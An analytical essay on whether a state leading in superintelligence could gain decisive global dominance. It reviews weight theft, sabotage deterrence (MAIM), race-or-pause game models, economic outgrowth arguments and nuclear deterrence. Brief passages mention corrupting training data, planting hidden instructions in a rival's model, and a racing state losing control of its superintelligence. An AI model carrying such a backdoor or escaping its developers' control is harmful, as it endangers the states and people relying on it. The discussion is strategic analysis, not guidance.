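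If the weights are secret, a rival can try to steal them. Delaney notes that if a rival that has fallen behind can still do this deep into an intelligence explosion, a large gap may never open. Ordinary espionage would struggle to keep up with AI research at ten times the old pace, because a secret that took three months to get out would be behind by what used to be two and a half years of progress. Stolen weights, by contrast, bring the thief level with the leader as of the day of the theft, since a model contains the results of all the research that went into it.

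The thief may then fall behind again for lack of chips. Suppose it can run a tenth as many automated researchers as the leader, and that ten times as many researchers make progress only about three times as fast because they get in one another's way. The thief would take six months to do what the leader does in about two. By then it would be roughly four months behind, or more if each advance helped the leader make the next one faster, and it would have to steal the next model as well.

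Security at AI companies has not been a serious obstacle to spies. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state needs only a previously unknown flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone to spy on most of them. A government that took over its country's AI research could presumably protect it better, but even the Manhattan Project had Soviet spies in it. Kokotajlo observes that the Soviet Union still took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb, so even good espionage may leave a gap. However, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and bombs from what its spies had learned, while a state that steals a model's weights has the finished product.

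### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that can't catch up could try to slow the leader down. Hendrycks and colleagues think any state that tries for a monopoly already faces this threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They argue that such a state endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of its superintelligence or loses it, so the rivals will disable the project before it succeeds.

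*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder that begins with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, which includes stealing weights, corrupting training data and making chips fail more often. It is followed by open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

The leader would struggle to protect itself, in their view. No current defence can stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it afterwards.

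Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises and gives his probability for each.

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China will attack the American project and delay it by at least six months (60%).
3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down and not risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney calls the premises "largely independent", but the multiplication doesn't require independence, because his figures for the second and third premises are conditional on the earlier ones.

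Multiplying separate estimates of the second and third premises would be a mistake, because China is more likely to attack if it expects the United States to yield, as Delaney recognises. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the American government would always yield and a 50% chance that it would never yield. China has a fair idea which is true, and attacks 90% of the time if the government would yield and 30% of the time if it would not. Overall, China attacks 60% of the time. Multiplying 60% by 50% gives a 30% chance that China attacks and the United States yields, but the true chance is 45%, which is 90% of 50%.

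A more serious problem is that Delaney misdescribes the 25%. He calls it the chance that sabotage and the threat of it will slow AI development by at least six months, but it is the chance that the United States also backs down. His second premise already includes a six-month delay, so on his own figures the chance of one is at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. Neither figure counts the case in which the threat alone keeps the United States from racing and China never has to attack. Delaney mentions this possibility, but it would make his second premise, as he defines it, false.

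For a state with a six-month lead, the 42% matters more, because a six-month delay would wipe out that lead if the rival kept working in the meantime. But Delaney expects the United States would escalate if China attacked its projects while racing ahead with its own, and thinks China would probably accept limits on its own AI to avoid that escalation.

The 30% chance that the first premise fails covers two situations. China might not expect to be disempowered because its nuclear weapons would keep it safe, and it would then have less to fear from an American monopoly. Or it might fail to see a real danger, and then nobody would try to stop the monopoly until it was too late.

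### Would the threat work?

Delaney took arguments for and against these premises from Hendrycks and his co-authors, from critics at RAND (an American policy research institute), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Delaney's own institute, and from Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to the critics. He also added some of his own.

One objection is that there is no clear red line for superintelligence. Unlike a nuclear strike, an AI project grows gradually, so the United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs in steps too small to provoke an attack. The reply is that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but it is more cautious than it would be if NATO countries never did so. China could also start with minor sabotage, which would show the United States what China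 wouldn't tolerate before either side did anything drastic.

This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that China notices the danger in time. If AI progress is too fast, China may act too late, and if it is too slow, the United States may never get a decisive lead. Delaney thinks an intelligence explosion lasting months to years would probably leave China enough time. But China would still have to judge what a superintelligence could do before anyone had one, and spies can't find that out the way they can find out how many chips a project has.

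China might also be too afraid of retaliation to act. Delaney lists options for China ranging from cyberattacks, hired saboteurs and the assassination of researchers to conventional missiles and nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could wreck electronics across much of the United States and set AI development back by years, but China is much less likely to choose the most severe options. The United States would probably recover fastest from the attacks China would be most willing to make. For example, a hacker who ruins one training run may delay the project by only a few weeks.

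The United States could also continue training in hardened sites or spread it across many locations. Delaney counters that AI computing is currently very centralised and that protecting it would take time, which might let China catch up. China could also plant hidden instructions in an American model, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then be afraid to trust its own system with weapons, and a superintelligence kept out of the military would be of little military use.

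Good security makes all this harder for China, but it might provoke a worse attack. If American companies' security kept China from seeing their work or quietly disrupting it, China would have less reason for confidence, and missiles would be its only remaining way to stop them. Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, and should put data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people. But a state that wants a monopoly needs strong security, because weak security also makes its model weights easy to steal.

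Hendrycks and colleagues seem too confident when they write that a state "can expect its AI project to be disabled" if a rival finds it an unacceptable risk. They make a good case that rivals could do a lot of damage, but it is much less certain that rivals would recognise the danger, agree on it internally and accept the risk of war. Delaney's figures reflect that uncertainty. Still, a 42% chance of losing six months is a serious problem for a plan that depends on a six-month lead.

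### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the case for racing to build superintelligence. That case assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. If so, the paper argues, Chinese leaders would find an American superintelligence as intolerable as American leaders would find a Chinese one, and would have good reason to attack the American project before it was complete.

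A state could race to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war in three ways, but Katzke and Futerman think each undermines the case for racing. Rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but that case assumes they do. The project might stay secret, but it would be too big to hide. Or rivals might hold back from attacking because they expect to win the race, in which case the race is close and the United States might lose it.

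A rival could attack with conventional missiles or computer viruses rather than nuclear weapons. This could make an attack more likely, since the rival might hope that the war would stay limited. It would have to attack before the superintelligence was finished, because if the finished system gave its owner a decisive advantage, rivals could no longer deter that owner.

Katzke and Futerman also warn that the state might lose control of its superintelligence, or that the people who directed the project might gain enough power to end democracy at home. If the state is certain to keep control, the first danger disappears, but the risk of war remains.

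They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. Good enough inspections can solve a trust dilemma by removing that fear. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections can only detect cheating, and something else has to deter it.

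Inspections may be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They write that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated with the economy, but Delaney describes AI infrastructure as closely integrated into both economic and military power. If companies build superintelligence in the same data centres that serve their customers, inspectors will have to find out what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

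The argument also shows only that racing is dangerous. A government that was sure its rival would race regardless might still consider racing less dangerous than coming second. A government that wanted supremacy for its own sake, and not just for safety, might accept the risk of war. Whether restraint is rational depends on how bad the possible disasters are compared with the benefits of winning.

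### Four strategic worlds

In a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose whether to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control and causing a catastrophe for everyone. A state that pauses avoids this risk.

A state gets 1 from a safe win and 1 − W from a safe loss, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 0, it doesn't matter who wins, and if W is 1, the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe costs each state C. The frontrunner leads by a capability gap Δ, and a larger σ makes it easier for luck to overturn that lead. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

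Each state compares the expected value of racing and pausing. Let s be the probability that a racing winner stays in control (0.85), let B = (1 − s)/σ, and let q be the probability that the *other* state would win if both made the same choice. Pausing is then the better response to a rival that pauses if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1

and the better response to a rival that races if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1.

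A state that is behind in the race is more likely to lose than the frontrunner, so it has more to gain by cutting corners. It therefore takes a worse catastrophe to make that state pause.

The results fall into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each pauses only if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table gives the values of C that lead to each world, calculated from these formulas for a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with σ = 0.1.

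| Frontrunner's chance of winning on equal terms | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Δ = 0) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% (Δ = 0.1) | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% (Δ = 0.2) | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Two evenly matched states will race if they consider a catastrophe less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If they consider it more than 8.9 times as bad, both will pause even without trusting each other. A government that took extinction seriously could easily put the ratio above 8.9, but one that expected only a bad accident might not.

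Pausing becomes easier if winning matters less or if luck matters more. For example, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for evenly matched states to about 0.8 and 2.2. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, σ measures how unpredictable the winner is. They interpret it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but the formulas always produce a winner.

They argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. Their evidence includes expert warnings since 2023, the creation of government AI safety institutes, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This shows that researchers and the public are worried, but it is weaker evidence about the people who would decide, since Rendall and colleagues describe a Trump administration determined to remove regulatory barriers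 to winning the race.

The pause in this model wouldn't prevent a monopoly. Even if both states pause, one eventually wins, and if the winner takes all, the loser gets nothing. The pause only makes the winner more careful. The model also ends as soon as one state succeeds, so the loser in it can't build a superintelligence later. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation.

The model also leaves out sabotage and war, which matter most if control is certain. A state that was sure it could control its superintelligence would not fear that racing would lead to catastrophe, so in this model it would have no reason to pause. Its rivals would have to give it a reason, such as the threat of sabotage or war.

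## Whether one country could outgrow all others

Rivals can use sabotage to stop an AI project that they recognise as a danger, but they may find it harder to decide when to stop a country that is only getting richer. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that the country that leads in AI might get a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the argument speculative, and he deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leading country.

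### Why growth might speed up

At present a country can use its income to build more factories but not to create more workers. AI that could do every job, including physical jobs through robots, would remove that limit. The country could then spend its income on more AI labour, which would produce more income to reinvest.

This loop alone gives only exponential growth, though the rate could be very high. If a country doubles its machines and AI workers, it doubles its output, and it can then double everything again in the same time. For growth to keep getting faster, something else has to improve as the economy grows, and the usual candidate is technology. A larger economy can do more research, and a new idea can make every worker and machine more productive at once, so doubling the inputs more than doubles output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the case for growth about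 ten times as fast as rich countries are used to, and gives these increasing returns as one of three related arguments for it.

In *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), the economist Cunningham supposes that the United States has AI labour equivalent to 100 million people and that this number doubles every year, so the total labour force soon roughly doubles each year too. In a standard model where labour has a two-thirds share, output then grows by 59% a year (2^(2/3) = 1.59) even if the country adds no capital. Cunningham puts this growth at only a third, which seems to be a slip. Capital would grow as well, so he expects output to double every year before long.

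Davidson illustrates faster-than-exponential growth with this formula:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output t years later, and k is a constant shared by all countries. The formula follows from Ord's growth equation when r is 2 and output replaces AI capability. A country's growth rate is k times its output, so a country with more output always grows faster than one with less. Here is what happens to two countries that start with outputs of 2 and 1 if k is 0.01.

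| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 49.5 | 200 | 1.98 | 99% |

The formula breaks down at year 50, when it divides by zero and the leader's output becomes infinite. A real economy would first run short of something it couldn't make more of, such as land, energy or minerals. The formula can only describe growth before that limit, so it matters a lot where the limit is. Suppose no country can produce more than 10. The leader reaches that limit in year 40, with 86% of total output, and stops growing. The follower reaches it in year 90, and the two then produce the same amount.

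The leader in this example is also 50 years ahead throughout, because the follower takes 50 years to reach the leader's starting output. A leader only six months ahead on a shared path would have to double in size between six and seven times in those six months to be 99 times as big as its rival. Davidson thinks that at the limits of technology both AI labour and physical infrastructure might double in weeks. That would be fast enough, but it is a guess about technology that nobody has built.

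### Getting past half of world output

Countries that trade with one another grow partly as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got AGI at once and the countries other than the United States traded among themselves, their combined economy would be three times as big as America's and would outgrow it. Davidson therefore concludes that a country, or a bloc of countries, must produce more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

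Davidson thinks the country leading in AI could plausibly outgrow all others. He compares it with Britain, whose share of world output rose about eightfold, from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. An eightfold rise in America's share would take it to an impossible 200%, so he instead multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight. That ratio goes from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the United States a bit over 70% of world output. The same calculation takes China from about a fifth of world output to two-thirds.

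Britain's rise shows that a technological leader can gain a lot relative to other countries. But that rise took four centuries, and Britain never came close to producing half of the world's output. By 1900 the United States and Germany had industrialised too.

A bloc might not need such a rise. Davidson says that the United States and its allies already produce over half of world output, though his rough shares for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to only 50.5%. Without Australia, the total would fall below half, but his list leaves out South Korea and some other allies.

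Even a country with most of the world's output would depend on foreign suppliers. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing advanced chips, and the United States would struggle to reproduce its work. Davidson supposes that a complete break in trade would cut every country's output to a third. The leading country's share of world output would then stay the same, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover the lost output in about 19 months. It could also decouple gradually, or threaten a break to get a trade deal that still let it outgrow the others.

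The assumption that everyone loses the same share of output favors the leader. If the leader produced 60% of world output, and a break cut its output by two-thirds but everyone else's by half, each side would then produce 20% of the original world total, and the leader would have lost its majority.

Outgrowing the rest of the world would also set a dangerous precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control the same share of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that the members might accept the risk, or use AI to make promises they couldn't break. He finds it more persuasive that a shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from splitting off.

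A government's power over its own territory is a good answer for a single country, but not for a bloc of allies. On Davidson's figures, the United States would have almost exactly half of the American-led bloc's output. Once the bloc had outgrown everyone else, the United States would need only one other member on its side to outgrow the rest of the bloc. European governments could foresee this.

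### Keeping the technology at home

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection, because other countries can copy technologies that the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technologies that already existed. AI has spread in the same way, and copying it doesn't require stealing a model's weights. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing how the model's performance changed with the amount of computing it used to answer. According to Davidson, the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. If a company sells access to its AI, rivals can train their own models on the output, and anyone who gets hold of a robot can take it apart.

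Trade would spread the technology further. A superintelligence in America would be worth more with factories to direct, and most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. Davidson expects American AI to tell German workers how to use German machines to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany. If several American AI companies competed, the German firms might keep most of the profit. He therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI.

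To prevent this, the American government would have to ban many sales that would make the country richer, accepting a smaller world economy in exchange for a larger share of it. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but in other respects its policy favours exports. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asks whether AI will separate the leading countries from the rest as industrialisation did, and describes the administration as seeking global dominance "through technology exports".

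Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doubts that the United States is coordinated enough today, and he thinks many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies to gain dominance. In his view, the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends the current chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also be able to enforce the necessary coordination.

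In his reply to Davidson, Kokotajlo argued that Davidson overestimates how much the leader's technology would spread to rivals. People take products apart at human speed, so their copies would be long out of date, as would any secrets their spies brought home. The leader could also keep its best AI and machines at home and sell the second-best, which would still be far better than anything its rivals could offer.

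Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too, either their own or rented from the leader. Kokotajlo accepted that if their AI were as good as the leader's, it might speed up their copying almost as much as the leader's AI sped up its inventing. So the two mainly disagree about how good the rivals' AI would be and how soon it would catch up. Davidson expects progress in AI software to level off eventually, after which other countries would get AI about as good as the leader's. The leader would have to do most of its physical growing before then.

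Much depends on the speed of that growth. Suppose a country with 25% of world output has six months before its rivals' AI catches up, and their output stays flat in the meantime. Its share would rise to 32% if its economy doubled once a year, and to 96% if it doubled every month. Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI. He later decided that the estimate should start from the end of the software explosion, when AI would be more capable, and that much faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought.

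The leading country would also have to stop its own companies from competing for foreign customers. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, suggests how a country might end up with only one company. Large companies have advantages over small ones, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales. But they can't grow forever, because the difficulty of coordinating employees rises faster than their number. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might mislead or obstruct each other, while 100 employees form 4,950. If all the workers were copies of one AGI that did what the chief executive wanted, almost all of the costs of conflicting aims would disappear. Dai thinks that some countries might therefore put their whole economy under one AGI, perhaps one that obeyed a single leader, and out-compete the countries that refused.

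This would solve Davidson's coordination problem, since an economy with one owner has no companies competing to sell its technology abroad. But Dai's argument covers only the inefficiency caused by conflicting aims. A central planner also has to find out what people need and what each factory can do, and copies of an AGI don't know this just because they share the same aims. An inefficient country can also fall behind for decades and still govern itself, rather than going bankrupt as a company would.

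Davidson even considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. He estimates the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion would have to double its capital nine times to overtake everyone else. If it had nine months before its rivals' AI caught up, it would have to double its capital every month. He thinks this is unlikely but surprisingly plausible.

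### Claiming resources in space

A country could also outgrow the others by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so Davidson suggests that a country able to collect the rest could raise output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials.

It's unclear whether space would help a country get ahead. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if others realised it would dominate them if it got everything. It would get more if the first to arrive could keep latecomers out, or if it could convince other countries that it would respect their sovereignty. Davidson leaves open whether either would happen.

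Space is more useful for making a lead permanent. In the example where no country could produce more than 10, the follower caught up by year 90. Suppose instead that in year 40 the two countries divide the solar system in proportion to their output. The follower can still learn everything the leader knows, but it will have only 14% of the energy. But the leader would have to defend its 86%, so whether its economic advantage lasted would depend partly on military strength.

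### RAND's model of a growing lead

Davidson was unsure whether diffusion would be fast enough to stop a leader from pulling away. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, models how diffusion competes with the forces that widen a lead. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance on any timescale that matters.

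The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology, how widely they use AI, and the hardware they have to run it. When investment is slow to respond, the model also tracks the gap in other capital, such as buildings and machinery. A gap of zero means the blocs are level.

In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. Once the leader's initial advantage has faded, two equations decide what happens next:

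change in technology gap = λx × (technology gap) + β × (use gap)

change in use gap = ρ × (technology gap) + λz × (use gap)

λx and λz are negative when the gaps tend to close by themselves, for example because the follower copies the leader. β measures how much the leader learns from using its AI, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. The lead fades if λx + λz is below zero and λx × λz is greater than β × ρ. In plain words, the forces that close the gaps must be stronger than the boost that each gap gives the other.

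For example, suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the lead fades, because their product, 0.01, is less than 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.9, the lead grows, because their product, 0.81, is greater than 0.04. Sytsma calls the second case a "flywheel", in which use improves the technology and better technology increases use. If λx is above zero, better AI speeds up the leader's progress by more than diffusion slows it. Sytsma treats this as an intelligence explosion, and with the values he allows for λz, it always makes the lead grow.

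The other three cases add slow investment, scarce hardware or both. Slow investment alone only delays the outcome. Scarce hardware limits how much AI the leader can use, but it can also protect the lead. A richer bloc can buy more chips, use more AI, learn more from it and get richer still, and its lead grows if this feedback is stronger than the tendency of the technology and hardware gaps to close. With both restrictions, the feedback is delayed, and the outcome depends on the technology, hardware and capital gaps together.

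Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's initial advantage lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. He checked how often the leader's income per person reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income per person to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster.

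| Initial advantage | Investment | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
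| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer initial advantage hardly affects how often the lead fades, but it makes a 100-fold gap more common. In the middle group of runs, the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years.

In all, 2,024 runs reached a 100-fold gap, and 1,942 of them (96%) had an intelligence explosion. The hardware loop drove another 80. The flywheel drove only two, mostly because a leader that uses more and more AI soon runs short of hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter article with the same title, gives a median time to the 100-fold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

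These percentages depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they can't be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had an intelligence explosion by assumption. Roughly 78% of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. The model shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether AI's self-improvement outpaces diffusion, but it doesn't show which is faster.

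The model also puts no limit on how large a technology lead can grow. If λx is 0.5, a lead of 65% grows by itself to about 10^32-fold in ten years. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap might become very large but would stop growing.

### How much a follower could do about it

Sytsma also tested how the follower could respond once the leader's income per person reached five times its own. The follower could restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to turn income into hardware, or try to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each response prevented a 100-fold gap.

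| Response | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict chips and hardware | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Restrict chips and hardware | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Restrict chips and hardware | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Keep the leader's AI out of markets | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Keep the leader's AI out of markets | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Keep the leader's AI out of markets | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

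The figures in the last column come from only about 80 runs. When strong restrictions failed to prevent the gap, they delayed it by an average of 1.3 years in runs with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years in runs without one.

Restrictions worked better when the follower imposed them earlier. With an intelligence explosion, strong restrictions imposed early worked about 25% of the time. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength, but his results only partly support this. Without an intelligence explosion, strong restrictions worked about equally well at any of the earlier starting points, and they succeeded three times as often as weak ones.

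A follower would also need some way to impose these restrictions. If ASML and the other essential suppliers were in the leader's bloc, the follower would have little to withhold.

Sytsma acknowledges the model's other limits. It assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, that its owners keep control of it, and that the parameters never change. He shows that imperfect replacement wouldn't necessarily prevent a decisive advantage, though it would affect how fast one developed. The model leaves out alliances and trade in goods, so it covers the German factories that worry Davidson only through a general rate of diffusion. It also measures income per person. If the follower has four times as many people as the leader, a 100-fold gap in income per person is only a 25-fold gap in total output. For one country to outgrow all the others, the "follower" in the model would have to be the rest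 of the world combined.

### Why many economists expect much less

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. Cunningham describes a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts compared slow AI progress with a "rapid" scenario for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. The experts thought this would add only about 1.5% to growth between 2025 and 2050.

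If that means 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year, output in 2050 would be about 45% higher than with slow progress. If only one country got this extra growth, and it started with a quarter of world output, its share would rise to about a third, still less than the rest of the world combined.

One reason to expect modest growth is that the tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest, as the factory schedule held back the drone that AI designed ten times faster. Cunningham replies that an economy with such bottlenecks doesn't have AGI yet, because he defines AGI as able to do every task a human can. He suspects that some economists predict modest growth because they think AGI in this sense is decades away. An economics professor commenting on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* similarly says that colleagues tend to tacitly assume AI will always be a tool in people's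 hands. But these assumptions can't fully explain the predictions of modest growth, since the survey asked about AI that was already better than people at most things.

Companies also take time to adopt new technology. Cunningham considers a case in which the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year, which would halve a fixed gap in about 20 years. If potential output doubles every year, it reaches 32 times its starting level after five years. Even with such slow adoption, actual output nearly triples in that time. Regulation could also hold growth back, but the rules would be harder to enforce as the gains from evading them grew.

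Limits on research are harder to dismiss. In a discussion published by Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell points out that a standard model of growth sets no limit on how much research people can do in parallel, so the model's rate of technological progress rises without limit as the number of researchers grows. But real researchers often have to see the result of one experiment before they can design the next. One can also model an economy in which AI does all the scientific work and growth is still only exponential, at a rate set by the growth of computing power.

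The takeover claim supposes that superintelligence already exists, so doubts about when AI will be able to do every job don't apply. But shortages of land and energy would still slow growth, as would the time it takes to build things and run experiments. These limits may not stop the leading country from eventually becoming far richer than all others, but they make it much less likely to happen within a six-month lead.

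### What economic weight would give the leader

Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage doesn't mean the leader can force others to obey. It would certainly help. A country with 99% of world output could spend as much on weapons as the rest of the world produced in total, using about 1% of its income. It could also buy foreign companies, pay for friendly politicians and offer other governments deals that would be very hard to refuse.

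But a country can't make others obey just by having a larger economy. The American economy is roughly 15 times as big as Russia's, and the United States still can't tell the Russian government what to do. Other countries can also tax the assets that the leading country owns on their territory.

The surest way for a country to outgrow the world would be to stop selling its technology abroad and learn to live without foreign goods, but this would leave it with much less economic leverage, one of its best tools. A country can put economic pressure on others only if they need something from it, such as its AI, its machines or its customers. North Korea, for example, buys almost nothing from the United States and has defied American sanctions for decades.

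## Whether superintelligence could disarm nuclear-armed states

North Korea can also defy the United States because it has nuclear weapons. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. They still can do little to coerce it on anything it cares about.

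In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon explains how nuclear weapons let a weaker state deter a stronger one. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to beat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Nuclear weapons removed that step, so a state that is losing on every front can still destroy the attacker's capital. A country with superintelligence could therefore have the best tanks, drones and factories in the world and still be deterred from invading Russia.

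Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, say the threat of nuclear retaliation played a central part in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the winner of the AGI race will not "rule the world" if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. If AGI undermines deterrence, LawAI says, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

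### What an attacker would have to defeat

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about the problem in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. They told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a "splendid first strike", disable the communications its leaders would use to order retaliation, or shoot down the missiles it fires back. An attacker would probably combine these methods, so that its missile defences would only have to stop missiles that survived the first strike.

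Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to destroy every submarine. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow channels to reach the open ocean, but even then it could never have destroyed them all at once.

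Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels and under bridges and move at night or under cloud cover. Silos can't move, but their crews can launch within minutes of a warning. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, so a silo may be empty when the attacking missile arrives.

Killing a state's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead. An essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point mentions reports that Russia has kept it. North Korea announced in 2022 that an attack on its nuclear command system would trigger a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately".

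Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and an attacker that overcame all this in one of them would have disarmed only that one. If it disarmed Russia first, China would probably send its missile trucks into hiding the same day. To dominate the world, the attacker would have to attack all its nuclear rivals at once or beat rivals that were ready for it.

### Why superintelligence might make it possible

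In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner bases his comparison with the Gulf War on how one-sided that war was. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 or 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

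He argues that better sensors could find a nuclear power's quietest submarines and its mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip into enemy territory and sabotage nuclear forces. If robots ran the factories, the leading state could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, in which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles, although more than half of what Iran fired was slow drones.

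The Gulf War is a poor guide to this kind of attack. The coalition could lose 31 tanks and still win easily, but a state attacking a nuclear power could lose a city to each warhead it missed. The coalition also spent much of the war hunting the trucks that launched Iraq's Scud missiles. Afterwards, a survey commissioned by the U.S. Air Force could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed any of them.

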